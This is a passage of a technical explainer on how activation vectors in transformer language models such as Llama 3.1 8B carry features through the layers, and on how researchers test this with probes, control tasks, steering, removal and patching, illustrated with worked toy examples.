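# What activation vectors encode in the early and middle layers of language models, and why single coordinates are hard to read

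## What an activation vector is

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps. The list for one piece of text at one step is an activation vector. Any information the model can use about a word (which word it is, whether it is a noun, whether it is plural, who is doing what to whom) has to be present in these lists in some form. Finding out which numbers, or combinations of numbers, carry which information is a large part of interpretability, the study of how these models work internally.

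### From words to numbers

Researchers often use Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, because anyone can download it. Before the model processes a sentence such as "The dog chased the ball", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Common English words usually get one token each, so this sentence becomes five tokens, while a rare surname might need three or four. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the vocabulary size as 128,000. "The" and "the" are separate entries, and the model can learn that they are the same word only through training.

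The model's embedding table has one row for each entry in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, each row has 4,096 numbers, and the whole table has about 524 million, all learned during training. The model looks up five rows for the sentence without considering the neighbouring words, so "ball" gets the same row here as in "She wore a gown to the ball". For this reason, *ICA Lens* (2026), a study of three smaller models, treats the embedding table as a view of token identity without context and analyses it separately from the vectors that the layers produce.

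### One vector per token, carried through the layers

The five rows then pass through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector by itself. Each part adds its result to the vector, which still has 4,096 numbers afterward. So the vector for "dog" after the last layer is the original row for "dog" plus 64 results, two from each layer.

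Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, with layers passing information to one another only by adding to it and reading from it. For word properties, the relevant activation vector is the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

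Researchers count these states in different ways, so the number reported for the same model can vary. Meta lists 32 layers for Llama 3.1 8B. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33, presumably because it counts the embedding as a layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) count 64 in *Transformer Dynamics* because they record the stream twice per layer, before the attention part and again before the MLP part.

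The number of coordinates, or width, is only loosely related to a model's overall size. In the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192 and the 405-billion-parameter model has a width of 16,384. Google's Gemma 4 E4B has a width of 2,560, according to *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has about fifteen times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but a smaller width, 2,880, according to the list of models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

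Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has activation vectors with 7,168 coordinates and does not use a plain running sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how the model's 93 layers are divided into eight blocks. Before each attention or MLP part, the model takes a weighted combination of the current block's partial sum, stored summaries of the finished blocks, and the original embedding. Unlike in Llama, an early addition can therefore reach a late layer at less than full strength even if no other layer cancels it.

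The vector encodes different information at different layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper that works mainly with Anthropic's Claude models, describes the vector at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication can turn the vector into a score for every possible next token. The paper's method turns the vectors in between into ranked lists of words. These lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. They then contain concepts relevant to the text for a long stretch of layers, before switching in the last few layers to the word the model is about to produce.

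That pattern is one reason to speak of early, middle and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B the early layers would be about the first ten and the late ones the last three or four, though the boundaries vary with the model and the method of measurement. Vectors in the first third of the layers may still hold information when their word lists are noisy, because a method that translates vectors into likely output words will miss information that has no close connection to any output word, such as the fact that the current token is a past-tense verb.

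### Only the words to the left

Llama and the other models named so far are decoder models, which learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. The prediction would be trivial if a token's vector could draw on later tokens, so the architecture prevents this. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, attention at each position collects information only from that position and earlier ones.

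In the example sentence, the vector for "dog" can therefore depend only on "The" and "dog", so it is the same at every layer in "The dog chased the ball" and "The dog was asleep". The sentence could still continue as "The dog chased by the fox escaped", where the dog is the one pursued, so at "dog" the model can encode at most a prediction that the dog will be the one doing something (a fair prediction for a noun so near the start of an English sentence). The vector for "ball" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model records that the dog did the chasing, it must do so in the vector for "chased" or a later word. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the older name "embedding" partly because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens.

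In encoder models such as Google's BERT, from 2018, each position can draw on the words on both sides. Much of the earlier research on grammar inside language models used BERT, and a result about its vector for "dog" may depend on later words, which cannot affect a decoder model's vector for "dog".

Many studies of decoder models avoid the restriction by recording only the last token of each text. Fernando and Guitchounts do this, and so does *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, on the grounds that the model computes its next-token prediction from that position. The last token's vector can use everything in the text, but it doesn't directly show what the model encoded at earlier tokens.

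### Coordinates, directions and projections

Each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation vector is a coordinate. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each coordinate, usually scaled to have length one. The projection of a vector onto such a direction is the sum of the vector's coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. If *h* is the activation vector, *f* the direction and *d* the width, the projection is h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + h_d f_d. A single coordinate is the projection onto the direction that has a weight of 1 for that coordinate and 0 for all the others.

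Three coordinates are enough to see how this works. Suppose that a tiny model had the vectors below for four nouns, and that three directions in it had the following weights (all the numbers are invented):

- animate: 2/3, 2/3, 1/3
- plural: −2/3, 1/3, 2/3
- noun: 1/3, −2/3, 2/3

| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Projection on "animate" | Projection on "plural" | Projection on "noun" |
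|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| dogs | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| ball | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| balls | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The projection of "dog" on the animate direction is 5 × 2/3 + 2 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 6. For "balls", the same weights give −2/3 − 2/3 + 4/3 = 0. The animate direction separates the dogs from the balls whether the word is singular or plural, and the plural direction separates singular from plural for both dogs and balls.

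Most research on activation vectors assumes, roughly, that each feature (a property of the input, such as "plural" or "animate") has its own direction, and that a token's vector is approximately the sum of the directions of the features that apply to it, each scaled by the feature's strength. Researchers have to test this working assumption, called linear representation, feature by feature, for instance by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property from the vectors.

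### Dense and entangled

People often complain that activation vectors are both dense and entangled, which are different problems. Activation vectors are dense if most of their coordinates are non-zero for every token. Features are entangled if they share coordinates, so that one coordinate reflects several of them.

The toy vectors are dense, since none of the twelve coordinate values in the table is zero. The third coordinate is 4 for both "dog" and "balls", because animacy and plurality each raise it. Someone who knew only that the third coordinate was 4 could not tell which of the two had raised it.

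We can also describe the same vectors by their projections onto the three directions. These directions are at right angles to one another and each has length one, so they can serve as new axes without losing any information. "Dogs" was (3, 3, 6) and becomes (6, 3, 3). The vector is as dense as before, with no zeros, but the first number now depends only on animacy, the second only on plurality and the third only on being a noun. The choice of axes, not density, made the original numbers hard to read.

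Conversely, vectors can be sparse while the features they encode are entangled. For example, a coordinate might be zero for nearly every word but non-zero for both plural nouns and past-tense verbs.

Density is easy to observe in real models. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 passages from Wikipedia articles through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged each coordinate over the passages. Most coordinates had small values in the early layers and grew steadily with depth, and they tended to keep the same sign from layer to layer. Entanglement is much harder to measure because it depends on which features one looks for. The toy model is also a simple case, with exactly as many features as coordinates and all the features at right angles. If a model represents more features than it has coordinates, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, no set of perpendicular axes can include a separate axis for every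 feature.

### Coordinates are not neurons

Popular accounts, and some technical ones, call the 4,096 coordinates "neurons". *Linguistic Minimal Pairs*, for example, lists Llama 3.1 8B as having "4096 neurons per layer". In current interpretability research, the word usually refers to units in the MLP instead. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a unit in the MLP's intermediate layer. Ferrando and colleagues also reserve "neuron" for the MLP, and use "unit" or "dimension" for individual values elsewhere.

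MLP neurons are different from the coordinates of an activation vector, and there are more of them. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096 coordinates but 14,336 neurons in each layer's MLP, 3.5 times as many, and 458,752 neurons across all 32 layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has the same width but 12,288 neurons per layer, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) notes when comparing the two models.

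Neurons and coordinates also do different things. A neuron computes one number, its activation, by applying learned weights and a nonlinear function to the whole activation vector. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The fixed vector has 4,096 entries, so a single neuron can change every coordinate. A coordinate only holds the sum of the contributions from many neurons and from the attention parts.

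There is a mathematical reason to expect neurons to be easier to interpret than coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the axes of the residual stream, and adjusting all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would give a model with exactly the same behaviour, so the arithmetic does not make the original coordinates special. Neurons can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change its results. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own.

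The distinction has become more important since autumn 2026, when several researchers reported that neurons are much more readable than the field had believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Both results concern MLP neurons, and neither gives any reason to think that coordinate 1,000 of the residual stream has one main job.

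Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression. For example, by the halfway point of Llama 3.1 8B, 229,376 neurons could have written to the same 4,096 coordinates, which is 56 neurons per coordinate.

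## How each layer changes the vector

Written as an equation, one layer's change to a token's vector is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Neither part reads the old vector exactly as it stands. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the update in four steps, where *h* is the vector that arrives at the layer:

1. a = Attention(Norm(h))
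2. h′ = h + a
3. m = MLP(Norm(h′))
4. new h = h′ + m

"Norm" stands for normalisation, which rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size. In Llama, it divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, then multiplies each by a learned weight. The attention part or the MLP works from this copy, while the residual stream keeps the unscaled original. A layer's computation therefore depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out.

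Llama's MLP takes h′ as input, so it can use what attention has just added. According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia, run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so the MLP can't use what attention adds until the next layer.

### What attention and the MLP can add

Attention brings in information from other tokens. It scores the relevance of the current token and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum transformed copies of the tokens' vectors. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "We were sitting on the river bank". A high score between "bank" and "river" means that the attention output at "bank" comes largely from "river", which helps distinguish a riverbank from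 a financial bank.

The MLP applies a nonlinear transformation to the token's own vector, which lets a neuron respond to a combination of features. For example, a neuron could become active only when the current word is "bank" and attention has already added information from "river". It could then add a feature for riverbanks to the vector, which neither word's vector contained before.

### One update for "dog"

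A stream with four coordinates is small enough to follow an update by hand. The numbers are again invented. Suppose that the vector for "dog" in "The dog chased the ball" arrives at a layer as (3, −1, −3, 1), and that the model has these two directions, each of length one and at right angles to the other:

- definite (the word follows "the"): ½, ½, ½, ½
- animate: ½, −½, ½, −½

Attention at "dog" puts most of its weight on "The" and adds 2 units of the definite direction, which is (1, 1, 1, 1). The MLP then reads a normalised copy of the result. One of its neurons responds to "dog" and adds 4 units of the animate direction, (2, −2, 2, −2).

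| Stage | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Projection on "definite" | Projection on "animate" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old vector | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Attention output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| After attention | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.9 |
| MLP output | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 4.0 |
| New vector | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.3 |

Both features contribute to all four coordinates. They change the first in the same direction, and its final value of 6 doesn't show how much came from the old vector, from attention or from the MLP. The fourth coordinate ends at 0, so it looks inactive, but attention raised it by 1 and the MLP lowered it by 2. The projections still recover both features exactly.

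### Successive vectors are very similar

The old and new toy vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In real models, the vectors before and after a layer are usually much more similar. Csordás and colleagues found that the similarity between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B was often close to 1. Fernando and Guitchounts found that it rises with depth in Llama 3.1 8B.

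For each of the 4,096 coordinates, Fernando and Guitchounts also checked whether the passages with high values before an attention or MLP step had high values after it. The correlations were typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and they grew stronger with depth. They were higher across attention steps than across MLP steps, which suggests that attention usually makes the smaller change. Small updates could explain this continuity, which the two researchers found surprising because nothing in the arithmetic of the stream makes its coordinates special. If each update is small compared with the vector, every coordinate will mostly keep its value, and so will the projection on any other direction.

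The finding that activity grows denser with depth is based on averages over many passages, so it reflects what the passages have in common. A coordinate that was always about 5 would look very active but carry no information about the text.

Cosine similarity calls for similar caution. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high values to a known tendency of transformer vectors to point in broadly the same direction regardless of the text. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classifies a run of later layers as "idle" because the similarity across them exceeds 95%. I would not call them idle on this evidence alone, because a perpendicular update a third as long as the vector would still leave a similarity of 0.95.

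Experiments by Csordás and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they skipped late layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the computations in the remaining layers changed little, but the next-token prediction changed about as much as when they skipped earlier layers.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the change each layer makes to the vector stays roughly constant through the early layers and then grows, fastest in the last third. Larger changes can occur with smaller angles between successive vectors only if the vector is getting longer.

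### The vector gets longer

The toy vector grew from 4.5 to 6.3 because each addition was perpendicular to the existing vector, and the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add up (20 + 4 + 16 = 40). *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the general version. If L contributions are independent and each has length one, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so its length is about √L, which would be 8 for the 64 contributions in Llama 3.1 8B. One more contribution of length one would turn that vector by only about 7 degrees. A later layer therefore needs a longer output to turn the vector as much as an earlier layer did, and that output lengthens the vector further.

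The measured growth in vector length varies widely between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports that the average length grew over five sampled layers by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in a Pythia model and 8.8 in a Llama model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), which also covers only part of each model's depth, reports factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that growth from the embedding to the final layers often reaches several orders of magnitude.

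The first token is an exception to this steady growth. In Llama models, this token is a special marker placed at the start of every text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tracks its vector through Llama-3.2-3B. The vector's length rises from 1.1 at the embedding to about 594 by layer 5, stays there until at least layer 20, and falls to 248 by layer 27. In the middle of the model, it is around 14 times as long as the vectors of typical later tokens, so including it can badly distort an average. A section below covers the related topic of very large coordinates.

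Normalisation removes the vector's length before each part of a layer reads it, so growth in length has little direct effect on what the layer computes, but it greatly affects how much the layer's output can change the vector. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update can substantially rotate a short vector but barely move a long one. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the residual stream it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models showed a similar pattern. The ratio was steadier in the Qwen 3 models, and in the 32B version the early layers contributed relatively less than the late ones.

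Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but most training runs include weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Some newer designs avoid the problem by changing the stream. The norm-agnostic design, for example, keeps the vector's length in a separate stream. This makes the layers' contributions more equal, and it lowered the training loss, most of all in the deepest models.

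### The middle layers write in the most varied directions

Researchers use effective rank to measure how much a layer's updates vary across tokens, which length and angle do not show. Effective rank is roughly the number of perpendicular directions over which a set of vectors spreads. If a layer added some multiple of the same vector to every token, its updates would have an effective rank of 1.

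Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured effective rank in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They first used a separate method to divide each model into phases. At every layer, they trained a linear map that adjusts the vector so that the model's output step can predict the next token from it, then compared the most important directions in the maps at neighbouring layers. On average, these directions became more alike over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stayed alike for about 59%, and diverged over the last 21%. In a 32-layer model, that would be about 6, 19 and 7 layers.

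| Phase | Share of depth | Rank of the vectors | Rank of the updates | Length of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | Rises to a peak | Below its peak | Growing |
| Second | 59% | Roughly stable | Peaks, in all eight models | Growing |
| Third | 21% | Becomes more concentrated | Falls, in seven of eight | Grows sharply, up to tenfold |

In the second phase, the layers keep writing in many directions, but the vectors become no more varied. Lombardo and colleagues infer from this correlation that new content is overriding old content, though they did not test this by intervening on the models. In the third phase, long updates in a few directions align the vector with the word that the model is about to predict.

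They also found that updates are nearly perpendicular to the existing vector at every depth. But they averaged the absolute value of the cosine, so this result cannot show whether the small parallel part of an update lengthens or shortens the existing vector.

### Layers also remove information

A layer can only add to the residual stream, so it removes something by adding a vector that points the opposite way. Csordás and colleagues looked for this by measuring the signed cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream. On ten grade-school maths problems, the values for Llama 3.1 70B were near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative until around the middle, where they turned positive. The researchers interpreted negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them.

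In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) found a similar sequence in Qwen2.5 models and some of their variants. The final switch from negative to positive came between 56% and 75% of the way through the layers in 35 of 36 combinations of model and test set.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a single cosine per layer is a coarse measure. If a layer erases one feature and writes another in a perpendicular direction, only the erasure affects the cosine's sign. A negative value could also mean that the layer is shrinking the component that all tokens share, which would remove nothing specific to the word.

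In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) searched the first half of each OPT model for MLP neurons that act as token detectors. OPT is a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as capitalised and uncapitalised forms. The largest model had 5,351 of these detectors.

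Voita and colleagues then compared the fixed vector that each detector adds to the stream with the model's output vocabulary, to see which next words it made more or less likely. The detectors promoted plausible next words, as earlier research had led them to expect. But for more than 80% of the detectors, the vector also pointed away from the tokens that activated the detector. A detector for "dog" would, in effect, subtract some "dog" from the stream. This showed that some of the current word's identity is explicitly removed, whereas the usual view had been that it gradually disappears under additions that help predict the next word. The comparison covers only directions that affect the output, so it leaves open how much of the word's identity remains in other directions.

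Some layers partly remove what the layer just before them added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of different layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Over about 100,000 tokens, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. If two adjacent outputs had the same length, a value of −0.2 would mean that the second cancelled a fifth of the first. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because for independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from zero. The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

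To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. The next layer opposed that contribution more strongly as it grew, in a nearly linear relationship, and MLPs did most of the correcting. Among the most prominent directions in the earlier layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others by about half.

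Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context from attention, removes those that do not fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation directly, but the cancellation itself is well supported. A vector recorded at one layer can therefore contain material that the next layer removes.

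### What accumulates

In Llama's arithmetic, every contribution accumulates at full strength, but the information in it can still disappear or become hard to use.

The toy vector for "dog" ended at (6, −2, 0, 0). If the next layer subtracts 2 units of the definite direction, the vector becomes (5, −3, −1, −1). The projection on "definite" falls back to 0, and the projection on "animate" stays at 4. The vector has lost a feature, but its number of non-zero coordinates has risen from two to four. So if vectors in later layers have more non-zero coordinates, they don't necessarily hold more features.

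A feature can also weaken because the vector grows. Suppose later additions make the vector ten times as long but leave its projection on "definite" at 2. After normalisation, that projection is only a tenth of its former size, so later layers may hardly respond to it, although a sensitive probe could still detect it.

A feature can also remain at one position after a later layer removes it at another. For example, if attention has already copied the fact that the dog is animate from "dog" to "chased", cancelling that feature at "dog" does not affect the copy.

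## How researchers test what a vector encodes

In the toy examples so far, the directions were known in advance. With a real model, researchers use probes to find the direction for a feature such as "plural" from labelled examples. To learn whether the model uses that direction, they change the vector and see how the output changes.

### Training a linear probe

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and their procedure is typical. They took sentences in which linguists had labelled the words, ran each sentence through the model, and recorded the residual stream at the target word at every layer. If a word was split into several tokens, they used the last one. They then fitted a separate probe at each layer by ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

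W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

- **X** holds the recorded vectors, with one row per training word and one column per coordinate. For 10,000 nouns in Llama 3.1 8B, it would have 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns.
- **Y** holds the labels. Each row has a 1 in the column for the correct label and 0 elsewhere.
- **XᵀY** is, for each label, the sum of the vectors of the words that have it. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.)
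- **XᵀX** records how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse keeps two coordinates that always rise together from counting twice.
- **λ** is a positive number that the researcher chooses, and **I** is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Adding λI keeps the weights small, and makes the formula work even with fewer words than coordinates.
- **W** is the result, with one column of weights for each label.

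Each column of the probe's weight matrix W defines a direction if we ignore the column's length. The probe takes the dot product of a new vector with each column and predicts the label whose column gives the highest score.

In a small example with invented numbers, the vectors have two coordinates. There are only two labels, so one column is enough, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. With λ = 0, the formula gives the weights 0.12 and 0.16.

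| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| dogs | 11 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| ball | −11 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| balls | −5 | 10 | +1 | +1 |

No cut-off on coordinate 1 separates singular from plural, because its values are −11 (singular), −5 (plural), 5 (singular) and 11 (plural). Coordinate 2 has the same problem, but the weighted sum of the two coordinates classifies every word correctly. In this example, raising λ to 100 would halve both weights, so their direction would not change.

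Four correct answers on the training words are weak evidence that the probe works, so researchers test it on examples left out of training. If "cats" had the vector (10, −1), its score would be 1.04, and the probe would correctly classify it as plural.

### Why high accuracy can mislead

A vector also encodes which word it belongs to, so a probe can memorize a label for each word. A linear probe with 4,096 weights per label can fit any labels to 4,096 vectors, as long as none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others. It could learn that "dogs" is plural and that "balls" is plural as two unrelated facts. Testing on new sentences won't reveal this if they contain the same words.

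Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking probes with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real labels, and each word kept its label in every sentence. "Dog" might always be labelled an adverb, for example. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

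Suppose a probe for ten equally common labels scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.50 on the control task. Its selectivity is the difference, 0.45. Guessing would score 0.10, so the probe can memorise a good deal, but not enough to explain its score on the real task. If a more powerful probe scored 0.96 and 0.91, its selectivity would be only 0.05, and memorising could explain nearly all of its success.

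The highest possible selectivity depends on the number of labels. It is about 0.90 for ten equally common labels but 0.50 for two, so selectivities for different properties can't be compared directly.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. The non-linear probes below are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

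| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good if judged only by real accuracy. The larger non-linear probe often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a category that the model had not assigned.

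Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for removing the ambiguity of real language, in which "run" can be a noun or a verb, and for being solvable with a simple lookup table. The experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) suggest another problem. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used vectors from a model with random weights instead of a trained one, so it depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. Low selectivity in an early layer may therefore mean only that the layer encodes word identity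 very clearly.

Researchers still regularly use selectivity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used it in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* to track twelve properties through the training of two Pythia models.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can find information that no single direction encodes. Suppose a property holds when exactly one of two features is present. If the four combinations sit at the corners of a square, the property holds at two opposite corners. No straight line separates those corners from the other two, so a linear probe fails and a non-linear one, such as a small neural network, is needed.

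Whether a property is linearly readable also affects how easily the model can use it. Each attention or MLP part begins by multiplying the normalised vector by a weight matrix, so the next part can use a linearly readable property directly. The model would need further computation to extract a property that only a non-linear probe can find.

A non-linear probe may be more accurate than a linear one because it memorises more, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that a property is encoded non-linearly. Li and Subramani therefore compared the probes' selectivity. Their non-linear probe, which had 64 hidden units, was less selective on average than the linear one, both for word identity and for inflection (grammatical forms such as plural or past tense). The non-linear probe was more accurate for word identity, but some of the extra accuracy appears to have come from memorising.

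Hewitt and Liang found a possible exception in grammatical structure when they tested probes on predicting which other word each word depends on. Even with settings chosen for selectivity, a non-linear probe reached 92.8% accuracy, against 91.0% for a linear probe adapted to pairs of words. They concluded that a linear method misses some of this information. However, the evidence is weak because the non-linear probe's selectivity was only 3.0.

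### Steering, removal and patching

A probe is a separate program trained on the model's vectors, so it can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Researchers test whether the model uses it by changing a vector partway through the model and running the remaining layers. The toy vectors above can illustrate the three main methods.

**Steering** adds a vector to a model's activations. A common choice is the difference of means, here the average vector for plural words minus the average for singular words. In the toy example the averages are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), so the difference is (6, 8). Adding it to the vector for "dog" gives (11, −2), the vector for "dogs".

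**Removal** deletes a vector's component along a direction. For a vector *h* and a direction *f* of length one, the new vector is *h* − (*h* · *f*)*f*, where *h* · *f* is the projection of *h* on *f*. The plural direction here is (0.6, 0.8). Removing it turns the vectors for both "dog" and "dogs" into (8, −6), so later layers can't use this vector to tell the two words apart.

**Patching** copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run "The dogs in the park" and "The dog in the park", replace the vector at "dog" with the one at "dogs" at one layer, and check whether the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Copying the whole vector transfers everything that differs between the two words, so the sentences should differ only in the property under study. The researcher can also copy only the component along the plural direction. Copying a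 whole vector has the advantage that the model produced that vector itself, whereas adding a large steering vector can push the activation outside its normal range.

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to measure the model's own output. When Li and Subramani added difference-of-means vectors for inflection, the predicted form usually changed, but their probe made the prediction, not the model. They acknowledge that they did not measure what the model would write. The experiment shows that a few directions separate the forms, but not whether the model uses those directions.

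Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the model's output, mainly in Pythia-70M. They split the vectors into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. After they removed the "plural" features from the subject of a phrase such as "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs, and the reverse change produced plural ones. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Other features in Pythia-70M also marked plural nouns, but altering them did not affect the verb, so a probe could read plurality partly from features that play no role in agreement.

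### Information that the model doesn't need

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied removal to BERT. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Because almost any change to the vectors could hurt these predictions, they compared the results with those from removing an equal number of random directions.

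One study trained a probe to predict from BERT's final layer whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was 85% accurate, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%, so word prediction did not depend on it at that layer, even though the probe could decode it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected word prediction.

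The finding that BERT does not use phrase boundaries applies only to that layer and task. In the 94% test, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions. Removing this information at certain middle layers also had some effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last layer.

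Repeated removal also deletes too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments with methods that remove less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for words with that label and the average for all other words. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94% before any removal.

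| Property removed | Repeated removal | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 62% | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 12% | 56% | 65% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 labels | 7% | 12% | 79% | 94% |

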